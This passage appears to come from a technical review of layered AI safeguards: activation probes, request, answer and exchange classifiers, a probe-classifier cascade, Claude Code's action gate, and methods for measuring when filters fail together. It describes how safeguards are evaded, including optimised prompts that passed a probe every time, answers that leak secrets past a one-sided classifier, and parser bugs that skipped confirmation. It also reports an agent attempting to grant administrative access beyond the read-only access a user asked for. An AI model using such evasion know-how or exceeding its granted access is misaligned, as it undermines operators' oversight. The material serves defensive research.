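Averaging over all tokens works badly for long documents. Suppose that 20 tokens of a 10,000-token document score 10 and the rest score −1. The average is

(20 × 10 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.98

When a linear probe averages over a very long prompt, a harmful passage has almost no effect on the average. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, such a probe missed 99% of attacks in prompts of that length.

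The preferred probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of those attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. Training an earlier design on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources. Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely in long documents, because there are more scores that could be wrongly high. One design that used the highest score for individual tokens wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

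Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend pairing a probe with a language model that classifies only the uncertain cases. In their test, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. They say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The preferred probe missed 42% of prompts designed to avoid detection, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

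### Probes against optimised prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a much larger gap between ordinary and adapted prompts. They trained a linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B and measured how well the probe's scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Vicuna-7B is a small open model that refuses relatively few harmful requests.

Their measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful prompts that a detector flags against the share of harmless prompts it flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.933, so with 100 prompts of each kind it ranked about 9,330 of the 10,000 harmful-harmless pairs correctly.

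At its working threshold, the probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. If a parsing fault hid such requests from every input filter but left the model's input unchanged, a probe like this could still stop most of them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then searched automatically for prompts that would pass the probe and that the model would answer. In three runs on 100 requests each, the probe blocked none of the 300 resulting prompts. On average, these prompts scored 66.4 points lower than the plain versions of the requests. The highest score was −10.5 and the threshold was −5.2, so a slightly stricter threshold wouldn't have caught any of them. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks a particular set of prompts, and an attacker can write different ones.

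The search could test every candidate against the probe, which a customer of a commercial service usually can't do. But this advantage doesn't explain the whole result, because the probe also blocked only 30 of 800 optimised prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it on, and just 100 of those 800 came from a search against that probe.

On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the probe blocked 48 of 100 prompts. In all 48 cases, the search had found no prompt that passed the probe. With no safeguard, the attack had succeeded in only one of these cases, so the probe added little protection there.

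The threshold was also unreliable on harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it to block about 1% of general instructions, but their main test used harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, and it blocked 26% of those. A second probe, on an early layer, had an AUROC of only 0.643 for detecting harmful prompts but 0.866 for telling two collections of harmless prompts apart, so it had apparently learned to recognise topics more than harm.

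Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a model's internal representations as much harder to manipulate than its final output. The Vicuna result shows that this can't be assumed for every model and probe, although Anthropic's probes use much larger models and are trained differently. A probe avoids the text parser's mistakes, but an attack that changes how the model represents a request can also lower the probe's score.

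### Judging an answer with its request

An answer classifier can block the reply "The Café table goes on sale on 3 May" because it contains the secret name, but if the model replies only "3 May", the answer contains nothing the classifier can flag.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier system, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may discuss. The answer classifier ran while the model was writing, so it could stop an answer partway through. According to Anthropic, the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7%.

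Anthropic replaced this pair because some harmful exchanges looked harmless when each classifier judged only one side. The new exchange classifier judges the answer together with the request. It would therefore read "3 May" next to "When does Café go on sale?" and could recognise the leak.

This makes the check depend on the request again. If the furniture company builds the exchange from the shared stage's output, the classifier may receive "When does the table go on sale?" followed by "3 May", which looks like ordinary customer service. The company should copy the request from the model's input instead, for example by converting its tokens back into text. A text classifier will still miss anything the model received as a picture or a recording, and a long conversation may not fit into the classifier's input window.

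### A cascade of probe and classifier

Running an exchange classifier on all traffic cost 50% more than running the separate pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, which they used to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. A linear probe reads the model's activations while the model writes its answer.
2. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the answer continues without further checks.
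3. If the score rises above the threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the exchange.
4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score, and blocks the exchange if the total is too high.

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the weighted total is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. A system with a limit of zero would let the answer continue, even though the probe's score alone was above the limit.

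The probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. Its training labels applied only to whole exchanges, even though a harmful exchange may begin with an innocent greeting. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position during training, with the weight growing exponentially with the probe's score there. If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the third receives about 98.7% of the weight. Training then barely penalises the probe for treating the greeting as harmless, but still heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

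The table compares four versions of the system. Computing costs are relative to the extra computation that the separate classifiers needed.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
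| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, which refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two-stage version without a probe refused fewer requests than the final system.

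Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

This is strong evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but weaker evidence that it is harder to defeat than its predecessors. If attempts were independent, a standard 95% interval based on one discovery in 198,000 would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. All three earlier rates in the table lie within that range.

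The probe and the external classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did, which is the more relevant finding for shared failures. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones. This suggests that reading activations adds information that another text classifier would not. The test used a fixed collection of earlier attacks, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would hold against an attacker who targeted both checks.

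The probe and the classifier also share weaknesses. They were trained on similar examples, so a gap in the training data could affect both. The classifier also runs only on exchanges that the probe flags. The operator could send it a random 1% of the unflagged exchanges, which would increase its workload by about a sixth and might reveal what the probe misses.

### Checking what an action would do

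An agent can do harm without writing a harmful sentence. The form of a tool call can also cause an action gate to misclassify it, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger found with shell commands. A better gate checks the call's resolved effect, meaning what the call would change once the gate has looked up every name, address and file in it.

Suppose the furniture company's agent proposes to "refund order 1047 in full". The proposal doesn't state an amount, so the gate looks up the order, finds that the customer paid £300, and refuses because the limit is £100. When the gate approves a refund, it should send the payment system the exact order number and amount it checked. Otherwise, a change to the order between the check and the payment could change the refund.

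Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate of this kind called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the gate judges an action by its real effect rather than the text of the command. If the agent runs a script it wrote, the gate judges the script's contents. The gate reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions.

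A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower second stage reconsiders anything the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. Together, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

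In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The gate therefore depends on the user's messages as well as on the command. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of a user message, so the task appears to have the user's approval. Anthropic checks the instruction before it reaches the second agent, while the gate can still identify it as the first agent's choice.

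According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a later version of the gate also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the gate with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic improved it, mostly by giving it more information of this sort. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

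In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models through hostile content succeeded with auto mode on. This is weak evidence that the gate works, because only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded without any additional safeguards.

### Permissions and confirmations

A permission limit doesn't require anyone to interpret the request. If the payment system limits the agent's refunds to £100, a £300 refund fails even when the gate has approved it. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control. The gate detected the mismatch, but if the agent had lacked permission to grant administrative access, the attempt would have failed even without the gate.

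Fixed rules can also take priority over a classifier. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, explicit rules that forbid an action in Claude Code run before the classifier, so it can't overrule them.

Google Chrome combines several of these measures. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, identifies hostile instructions in web content as the main new threat to agents that browse the web. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* describes a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and is isolated from untrusted web content. Chrome also separates the agent's access to different websites and asks users to confirm some actions, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

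Asking a person to confirm a step makes most sense when nobody can reverse it, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file. People pay little attention if an agent asks too often. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval requests. They blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic gate blocked 89%. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

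The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Even so, its figures on real use suggest a similar habit, since users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. An operator should therefore ask for approval rarely and describe the effect plainly, for example "Refund £300 to this customer? You can't undo this."

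A confirmation step also depends on parsing the tool call correctly. NVD's *CVE-2025-54795 Detail* records a command parsing error in early versions of Claude Code that allowed an untrusted command to run without the usual confirmation, so the user had no chance to reject it. Anthropic fixed the error in version 1.0.20. Tenable's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) describes a second parsing error with the same effect, fixed in version 1.0.105. To exploit either flaw reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the agent's context.

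### What the checks still share

The table assumes layout (b). A check that uses a copy of the request from the shared stage inherits that stage's errors.

| Check | Depends on the model's representation | Depends on a copy of the request | Depends on the tool-call parser | Other dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | No | Yes | No | Its own tokeniser or rules |
| Activation probe | Yes | No | No | Training examples |
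| Answer classifier | No | No | No | Correct decoding of the answer |
| Exchange classifier | No | Yes | No | Correct decoding of the answer |
| Cascade of probe and exchange classifier | Yes | Yes | No | The probe must flag the exchange first |
| Action gate | No | Yes, to judge what the user authorised | Yes | Accurate records of orders, files or destinations |
| Permission limit in the receiving system | No | No | No | The right account and limit |
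| Confirmation by a person | No | No | Yes | The person's attention |

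## Testing the shared stage and measuring joint failure

An operator can test a shared stage with harmless inputs and ordinary software tools. The order of the tests below matters, because engineers can't test a copy of the input until they know it exists.

### Listing what each component reads

The first step is to list every intermediate copy of a request, the program that makes it, and every component that reads it. For the furniture company's assistant that serves both customers and staff, the list might look like this:

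| Copy | Made by | Read by |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | The sender's app | Text extractor, message parser, target model |
| Extracted text | Text extractor | Normaliser |
| Normalised text | Normaliser | Keyword rules, prompt-attack classifier, harm classifier |
| Sender's role | Message parser | Keyword rules, prompt-attack classifier, answer classifier, action gate |

More checks depend on the sender's role than on the text of the message, so the company should test the message parser at least as carefully as the normaliser.

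Published designs contain similar dependencies. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a prompt filter that translates every non-English prompt into English before any of its detection modules receive it. The filter also pads or cuts all sequences to 64 tokens. Translation helps the modules recognise attacks in more than 100 languages, but a mistranslation would reach every module.

Diagrams go out of date, so engineers should check the list against the running system. They can send 1,000 varied harmless requests and log a hash of the input each filter receives. If two filters' hashes match on every request, their inputs are prepared the same way in practice. Tracing software can provide much of this record. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records calls to language models and messages between agents.

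### Normalising twice

The second test runs the stage's output through the stage again. If the output changes, the first pass did not produce a canonical form. For example, a stage that decodes percent-encoding only once fails on "Caf%25C3%25A9" because the second pass decodes it further.

A stage that passes this test on every input is idempotent. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes the normaliser in its detector of AI-written text as idempotent. The normaliser replaces look-alike letters using a lookup table, converts typographic quotes and dashes to ASCII, removes accents, deletes invisible format characters and collapses repeated spaces, in that order.

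The look-alike table determines whether such a sequence is idempotent. Suppose the table maps the Cyrillic letter е to the Latin e but has no entry for the Russian letter ё. On the first pass, the look-alike step leaves ё alone, and the accent step then turns it into the Cyrillic е. On the second pass, the look-alike step turns that into a Latin e, which an engineer who tested only English text would not notice.

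A stage can be idempotent and still be wrong, as a program that deletes every message would be. Testing therefore also needs two short lists of input pairs. One list has pairs that should come out the same, such as the two spellings of é, and the other has pairs that should stay different, such as "the Café table" and "the cafe table". Somebody has to write these pairs by hand, whereas the idempotence test can run automatically on millions of inputs without anyone specifying the correct outputs.

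### Comparing the stage with the target model

Differential testing gives the same input to two or more programs and compares the results (*PickleFuzzer*, 2026). It suits parsers well because a disagreement is informative even if nobody knows which program is right.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) applied the method to eight coding agents that use layout (b). Each agent parses a proposed shell command, decides whether to allow it, and then passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Li gave each command to the vendor's unmodified checker and separately ran it in a shell inside an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. A command counted as a failure only if the checker allowed it and its observed effects broke the test policy, so malformed commands that did nothing could not inflate the failure count.

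Li catalogued 17 distinct causes of failure. One was a defect in an open-source parser that affected two of the eight products.

A language model's reading of a message leaves no changed files to inspect, so the operator has to infer it from the model's answer. One harmless way to do this is as follows:

1. A program writes a random six-digit product number into a message or file, and varies the encoding, page layout, file type and position.
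2. The shared stage processes the file, and the program checks whether the number is still in the output.
3. The target model receives the original file and the question "Which product number does this contain?"
4. The program compares the two results.

The number is random so that the model can't guess it. Suppose the stage loses the number in 150 of 10,000 files, and the model finds it in 120 of those. In these 120 files, or 1.2% of the total, the filters could miss something that the model would act on. The other 30 are harmless for now, but a more capable model might read some of them. The 1.2% is not an estimate of q for real traffic, because unusual formats are far more common in the generated files than in the files customers send.

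The comparison should use the complete production model, including its tokeniser. *TokSuite* (2025) lists tokenisers that apply NFD, NFC, NFKC or no Unicode normalisation. If the shared stage preserves "x²" but the model's tokeniser applies NFKC, which converts it to "x2", the filters and the model still read different text.

*Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) audited four biomedical literature databases with a procedure that is also useful for testing how the shared stage handles single characters. It compared the text that each database returned with a reference copy, using a list of characters fixed before data collection. It measured missing records separately from altered ones and inspected the raw responses to find what had replaced each lost character. An operator should likewise separate blank output from altered output, since the two faults usually have different causes.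 The reference copy also needs checking, because somebody may already have normalised it.

If 10,000 random inputs produce no disagreement, the standard 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate is still about 0.03%. That limit applies only to the kind of inputs the program generates, and an attacker can choose another kind.

For some simple components, a proof can replace sampling. *Certified Splitting* (2026) considers tokenisers that always take the longest matching token from a set that a regular grammar can define. It proves that an algorithm can decide whether two such tokenisers ever split an input differently, and produce an example if they do. Many language models instead use tokenisers that merge pairs of characters in a learned order. The theorem doesn't directly cover these, but it could still help with a small, strict input format.

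### Breaking the stage on purpose

The fourth test uses fault injection to measure how much the rest of the system can still catch after the stage has failed. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, describes fault injection as deliberately introducing faults at chosen interfaces and observing the effects downstream. Engineers use this method for faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live service.

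The relevant interface here is the point where the stage passes its output to the filters. In a test copy of the service, with no access to real accounts or payments, engineers can replace that output with:

- a blank text;
- the first half of the text;
- the full text with one name altered;
- the full text with the sender's role changed from customer to staff.

The replacement should look valid and raise no error, because a crash would test only whether the system fails open or closed. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), for example, a fault injector replaced the results of AI agents' tool calls with empty or incomplete responses that still carried a success code.

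Every filter should run on every test request, even after another has blocked it. In a cascade that stops at the first block, nobody can tell whether the later filters would have fired.

Suppose the furniture company sends 500 forbidden requests through the test system. When the stage works, the system blocks 490. When the stage returns blank text, the input checks block none, but the answer classifier and the action gate still stop 350. A real fault of this kind would let through 30% of such requests instead of 2%. If the answer classifier alone accounts for 340 of the 350, it is another single point of failure when the stage is down.

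The company should record whether anything raised an alarm. A forty-page PDF that yields no text is suspicious, and one extra rule could send such files to a human reviewer. The company should also inject faults in pairs, since the experiment by Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggests that a missing field may do little damage until a second one is also missing.

### Testing again after an update

An update to a PDF library or a Unicode table can change the stage's output even when the company's own code stays the same. If the company saves its test inputs and their outputs, it can rerun the inputs after each update and inspect only the outputs that changed. If 12 outputs out of 100,000 changed, a person could easily check them.

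When the target model changes, the stage must be compared with it again. Retraining a filter can also matter. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalising the training text removed the disguised examples from which the detector had learned to resist disguises. The detector is now trained on raw text, and text is normalised only when the detector is in use.

Model providers can also switch models without the operator noticing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test actions, but the older Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the response field that names the model. An operator should save this field with every test result.

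A language-model judge may also change its verdict when nothing has been updated. Between 10% and 16% of the exact verdicts changed when Yang submitted about 100 actions to each of three judges one at a time instead of in batches of ten. The operator needs at least two runs of the old version to tell an update's effect from this ordinary variation.

### Measuring whether two filters miss the same inputs

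These tests find faults in the stage, but they don't measure how often the filters fail together. For two filters, the usual measure is φ (phi), the ordinary correlation coefficient for outcomes with only two values, here 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and joint miss rate J, it is

φ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This is the earlier formula for the joint miss rate of two filters, solved for the correlation (ρ there, φ here). φ is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same inputs. A negative value means that each filter tends to catch what the other misses.

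φ can't reach 1 when two filters have different miss rates. If one misses 1% of harmful inputs and the other misses 10%, φ can't exceed about 0.30, even if the weaker filter misses everything that the stronger one misses. In that case, an operator who took 0.30 as a sign of mild overlap would be badly wrong. Yang therefore also divides φ by the maximum that the two miss rates allow.

### How many independent filters a set is worth

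φ compares only two filters at a time. Yang proposes a measure for a set of any size, called the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent filters, each with the set's typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate the operator observed:

n = ln J / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the k filters' individual miss rates, which is the kth root of the product of those rates. If the filters fail independently, J equals g to the power k, so n equals k. If the filters tend to catch what the others miss, n is higher than k.

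In the earlier example of three filters behind a stage that blinds them all on 1% of harmful inputs, each filter misses 10.9% overall and the joint miss rate is 1.099%, so

n = ln 0.01099 / ln 0.109 ≈ 2.04

The three filters do the work of about two independent ones. Adding a fourth filter raises n only to 2.07.

| Filters behind the stage | No shared fault | Fault on 0.1% of harmful inputs | Fault on 1% of harmful inputs |
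|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.71 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.97 | 2.07 |
| Limit for any number | None | 3.01 | 2.08 |

With the larger fault, even a hundred filters of this quality would be worth fewer than 2.08 independent ones.

The measure has a floor, which is the value of n when the filters overlap as much as possible. The joint miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of the best filter, so the floor is

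ln (lowest single miss rate) / ln g

The floor is 1 if all the filters have the same miss rate, and higher otherwise. For two filters that miss 1% and 10%, it is about 1.33. A result of 1.33 for this pair would mean that the weaker filter catches nothing that the stronger one misses, not that the pair protects a third better than one filter.

Weak filters can still have a high n. Three independent filters that each miss half of all harmful inputs have an n of 3 but let 12.5% of those inputs through. An operator should report n, its floor and the joint miss rate.

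### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang applied this measure to 1,119 actions that AI agents might propose, such as commands that delete files or change cloud settings. A correct filter would block 560 of them. The filters were one rule layer with 174 text patterns and four language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

| Pair | Miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Observed joint miss rate | n |
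|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |

The correlation between the two judges (φ) is about 0.43. Another judge, from DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as Anthropic's judges overlapped with each other, so using judges from different companies added little independence.

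These figures count a judge's request for human review as a catch, but such a request doesn't stop anything if a service has no reviewer. Five of Yang's conclusions reverse depending on whether these requests count as catches. When they don't, any two of the four main judges were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent filters, and the rule layer with any one of those judges was equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09.

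Yang also measured what a new filter adds to three existing judges, using each of the four possible sets of three from a pool of four judges. On the stricter count, adding the rule layer stopped a total of 86 actions that the three judges had missed, compared with 22 for adding the remaining judge.

An extra pack of rules for cloud services then cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the total stayed at 86. The judges had already caught nearly all of the additional actions the new rules caught, and no set of three judges had missed any of them. Testing the rule layer alone would have shown a clear improvement, even though the complete system was no safer on these actions.

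The result for rules and judges is less secure than the one for pairs of judges. Yang also wrote the earlier report on AgentTrust, the system that supplied the rules. Its developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after failures on another. On the third collection, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. On a separate collection from another team, the rules and judges overlapped more, at a level about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang looked for statistical proof of independence but did not find it.

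None of these tests included an adversary who adapted to the filters. An attacker who knows the rules can look for an action that none of them matches, so a value of n near 2 offers no assurance against that attacker.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied adapting attackers and found that "failing together" can mean three different things:

- Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is the tendency of the same harmful requests to succeed against two filters when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each filter.
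- Prompt-level co-failure is the tendency of the same prompt to pass both filters. The formula for φ and the joint miss rate applies to this quantity.
- The assembled-stack residual is the attacker's success rate against the complete system.

One wording of a question about the Café table might pass the keyword rules and another might pass a classifier, while no single wording passes both. The request would then count as a shared weakness if failures are counted by behaviour, but not if they are counted by prompt.

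The system had seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. Two checked the text for unlikely wording or odd tokens, two were activation probes, and one was a guard model with eight billion parameters. The sixth was an instruction that encouraged the model to refuse, and the seventh ran several slightly altered copies of the prompt and took a majority vote on the answers.

For each safeguard, an automated search tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, in three runs with different random seeds. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search three times with no safeguard. Successes in any two of these unprotected runs correlated at 0.564 to 0.658, averaging 0.620. Since no safeguard was present, the correlation arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, so the same ones tend to succeed each time.

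The study couldn't distinguish any pair's correlation from the baseline correlation that the attack produced by itself. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which would look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses if there were no baseline. Only five pairs exceeded 0.620, and by at most 0.026, while the three baseline values were spread over 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide.

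The safeguards' common failures couldn't be attributed to any particular pairing in this experiment, but that doesn't show that the safeguards failed independently. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without protection lowered the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. The six pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110, mainly because that model blocked almost everything and left few misses to compare.

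An experiment can introduce its own common cause. In an earlier version of the study, runs against different safeguards used the same sequence of random numbers. If neither safeguard affected the search, both runs performed the same search and produced almost the same results, which looked like correlated failure.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared safeguards prompt by prompt, running 800 finished prompts through each one. Two safeguards blocked none of the prompts, so their outcomes correlated perfectly with each other, but also with the outcomes of the run without a safeguard. An operator who omits the unprotected run could mistake two filters that block nothing for two filters that share a weakness.

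The complete system performed worse than the separate tests predicted. With the guard model removed, the attack succeeded against all six remaining safeguards in separate tests on 47.3% of requests, but it succeeded against the six combined on 57.3%. The full set of seven also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to safeguards that change the model's instructions or the prompt, which affects the rest of the system. This is a practical reason to test filters behind the real shared stage instead of adding up results from separate tests. Their attack results cover single prompts, two small models and two kinds of automated search. The guard model let through 3% of attempts under one kind of search and 19% under the other, so its ranking against the other safeguards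 could change with a different attacker.

### The missing experiment

Neither study isolates the effect of a shared parser. In every version of Yang's test, the judges received the same text for each action rather than separately prepared copies. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a built-in normaliser that rewrites disguised shell commands. If that normaliser was active in Yang's tests, the rules and the judges differed in how their input was prepared as well as in how they assessed it, and either difference could help explain why they rarely missed the same actions.

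Yang's data provide weak evidence that disguised text wasn't the main cause of the judges' joint misses. Of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, 65 used encoded or indirect commands, and pairs of judges missed these together less often than other actions of similar difficulty. But the comparison rests on at most three such joint misses per pair, and it doesn't test what happens when a parser loses the text before the judges receive it.

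Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all protect the same model. They note that testing this idea would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed. Similarly, testing whether a shared parser makes safeguards fail together would require changing the parser while keeping the safeguards fixed.

The closest published evidence comes from Zanolini (2026), *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, which varied the source of information instead. Twelve small language models from four families were asked to approve payments, and one model from each family read each of three sources of evidence. Every reliable attack that led a model to approve a fraud came through one source and affected only models that read that source. A rule that required approvals based on at least two sources was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked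 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%. But three parsers reading one forged invoice would all report the same false account number, so the result supports using independent records more directly than using independent parsers.

The missing experiment would keep the filters, inputs and target model the same and change only how the inputs are prepared. It could use three filters, such as a rule set, a small classifier and a language-model judge, and three parsers written by different teams. The forbidden content can be invented product names, so the test is harmless.

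1. Each parser processes every input, starting from the original bytes.
2. Each filter judges all three parsed versions, which gives nine verdicts per input.
3. The target model receives the original and answers a question about it. This shows whether it could recover the forbidden name.
4. The researchers calculate the joint miss rate for shared preparation by giving all three filters parser A's version, then B's, then C's, and averaging the results.
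5. They calculate the rate for separate preparation by averaging the six ways to give each filter a different parser.

Both averages use every filter with every parser equally often, so the single miss rates are the same in both conditions and any difference in the joint miss rate comes from sharing. Without this balance, separate preparation might look better only because one of the extra parsers was better. The same nine verdicts also cover the 18 arrangements in which exactly two filters share a parser.

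Testing a correct copy of each text, checked by a person, would add three more verdicts and show which misses would occur even with perfect parsing. The researchers should also test harmless inputs, because separate parsers may cause more wrong refusals.

The test needs a large set of inputs. In the earlier example with easy and hard files, the joint miss rate was 0.70% with one shared parser and 0.27% with three separate ones. A set of 560 forbidden inputs, the size of Yang's, would produce about four joint misses with the shared parser and one or two with separate parsers. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 4,100 inputs in each condition, according to a standard formula for comparing two separate groups. Using the same inputs in both conditions could reduce this number.

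A second part should measure the effect of people deliberately looking for faults. Testers would get equal time to attack the complete system with shared and with separate preparation, again using only the invented names. The researchers would also need several runs without filters to set a baseline. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that two runs gave a misleading baseline, because a third run moved five pairs from below it to above it.
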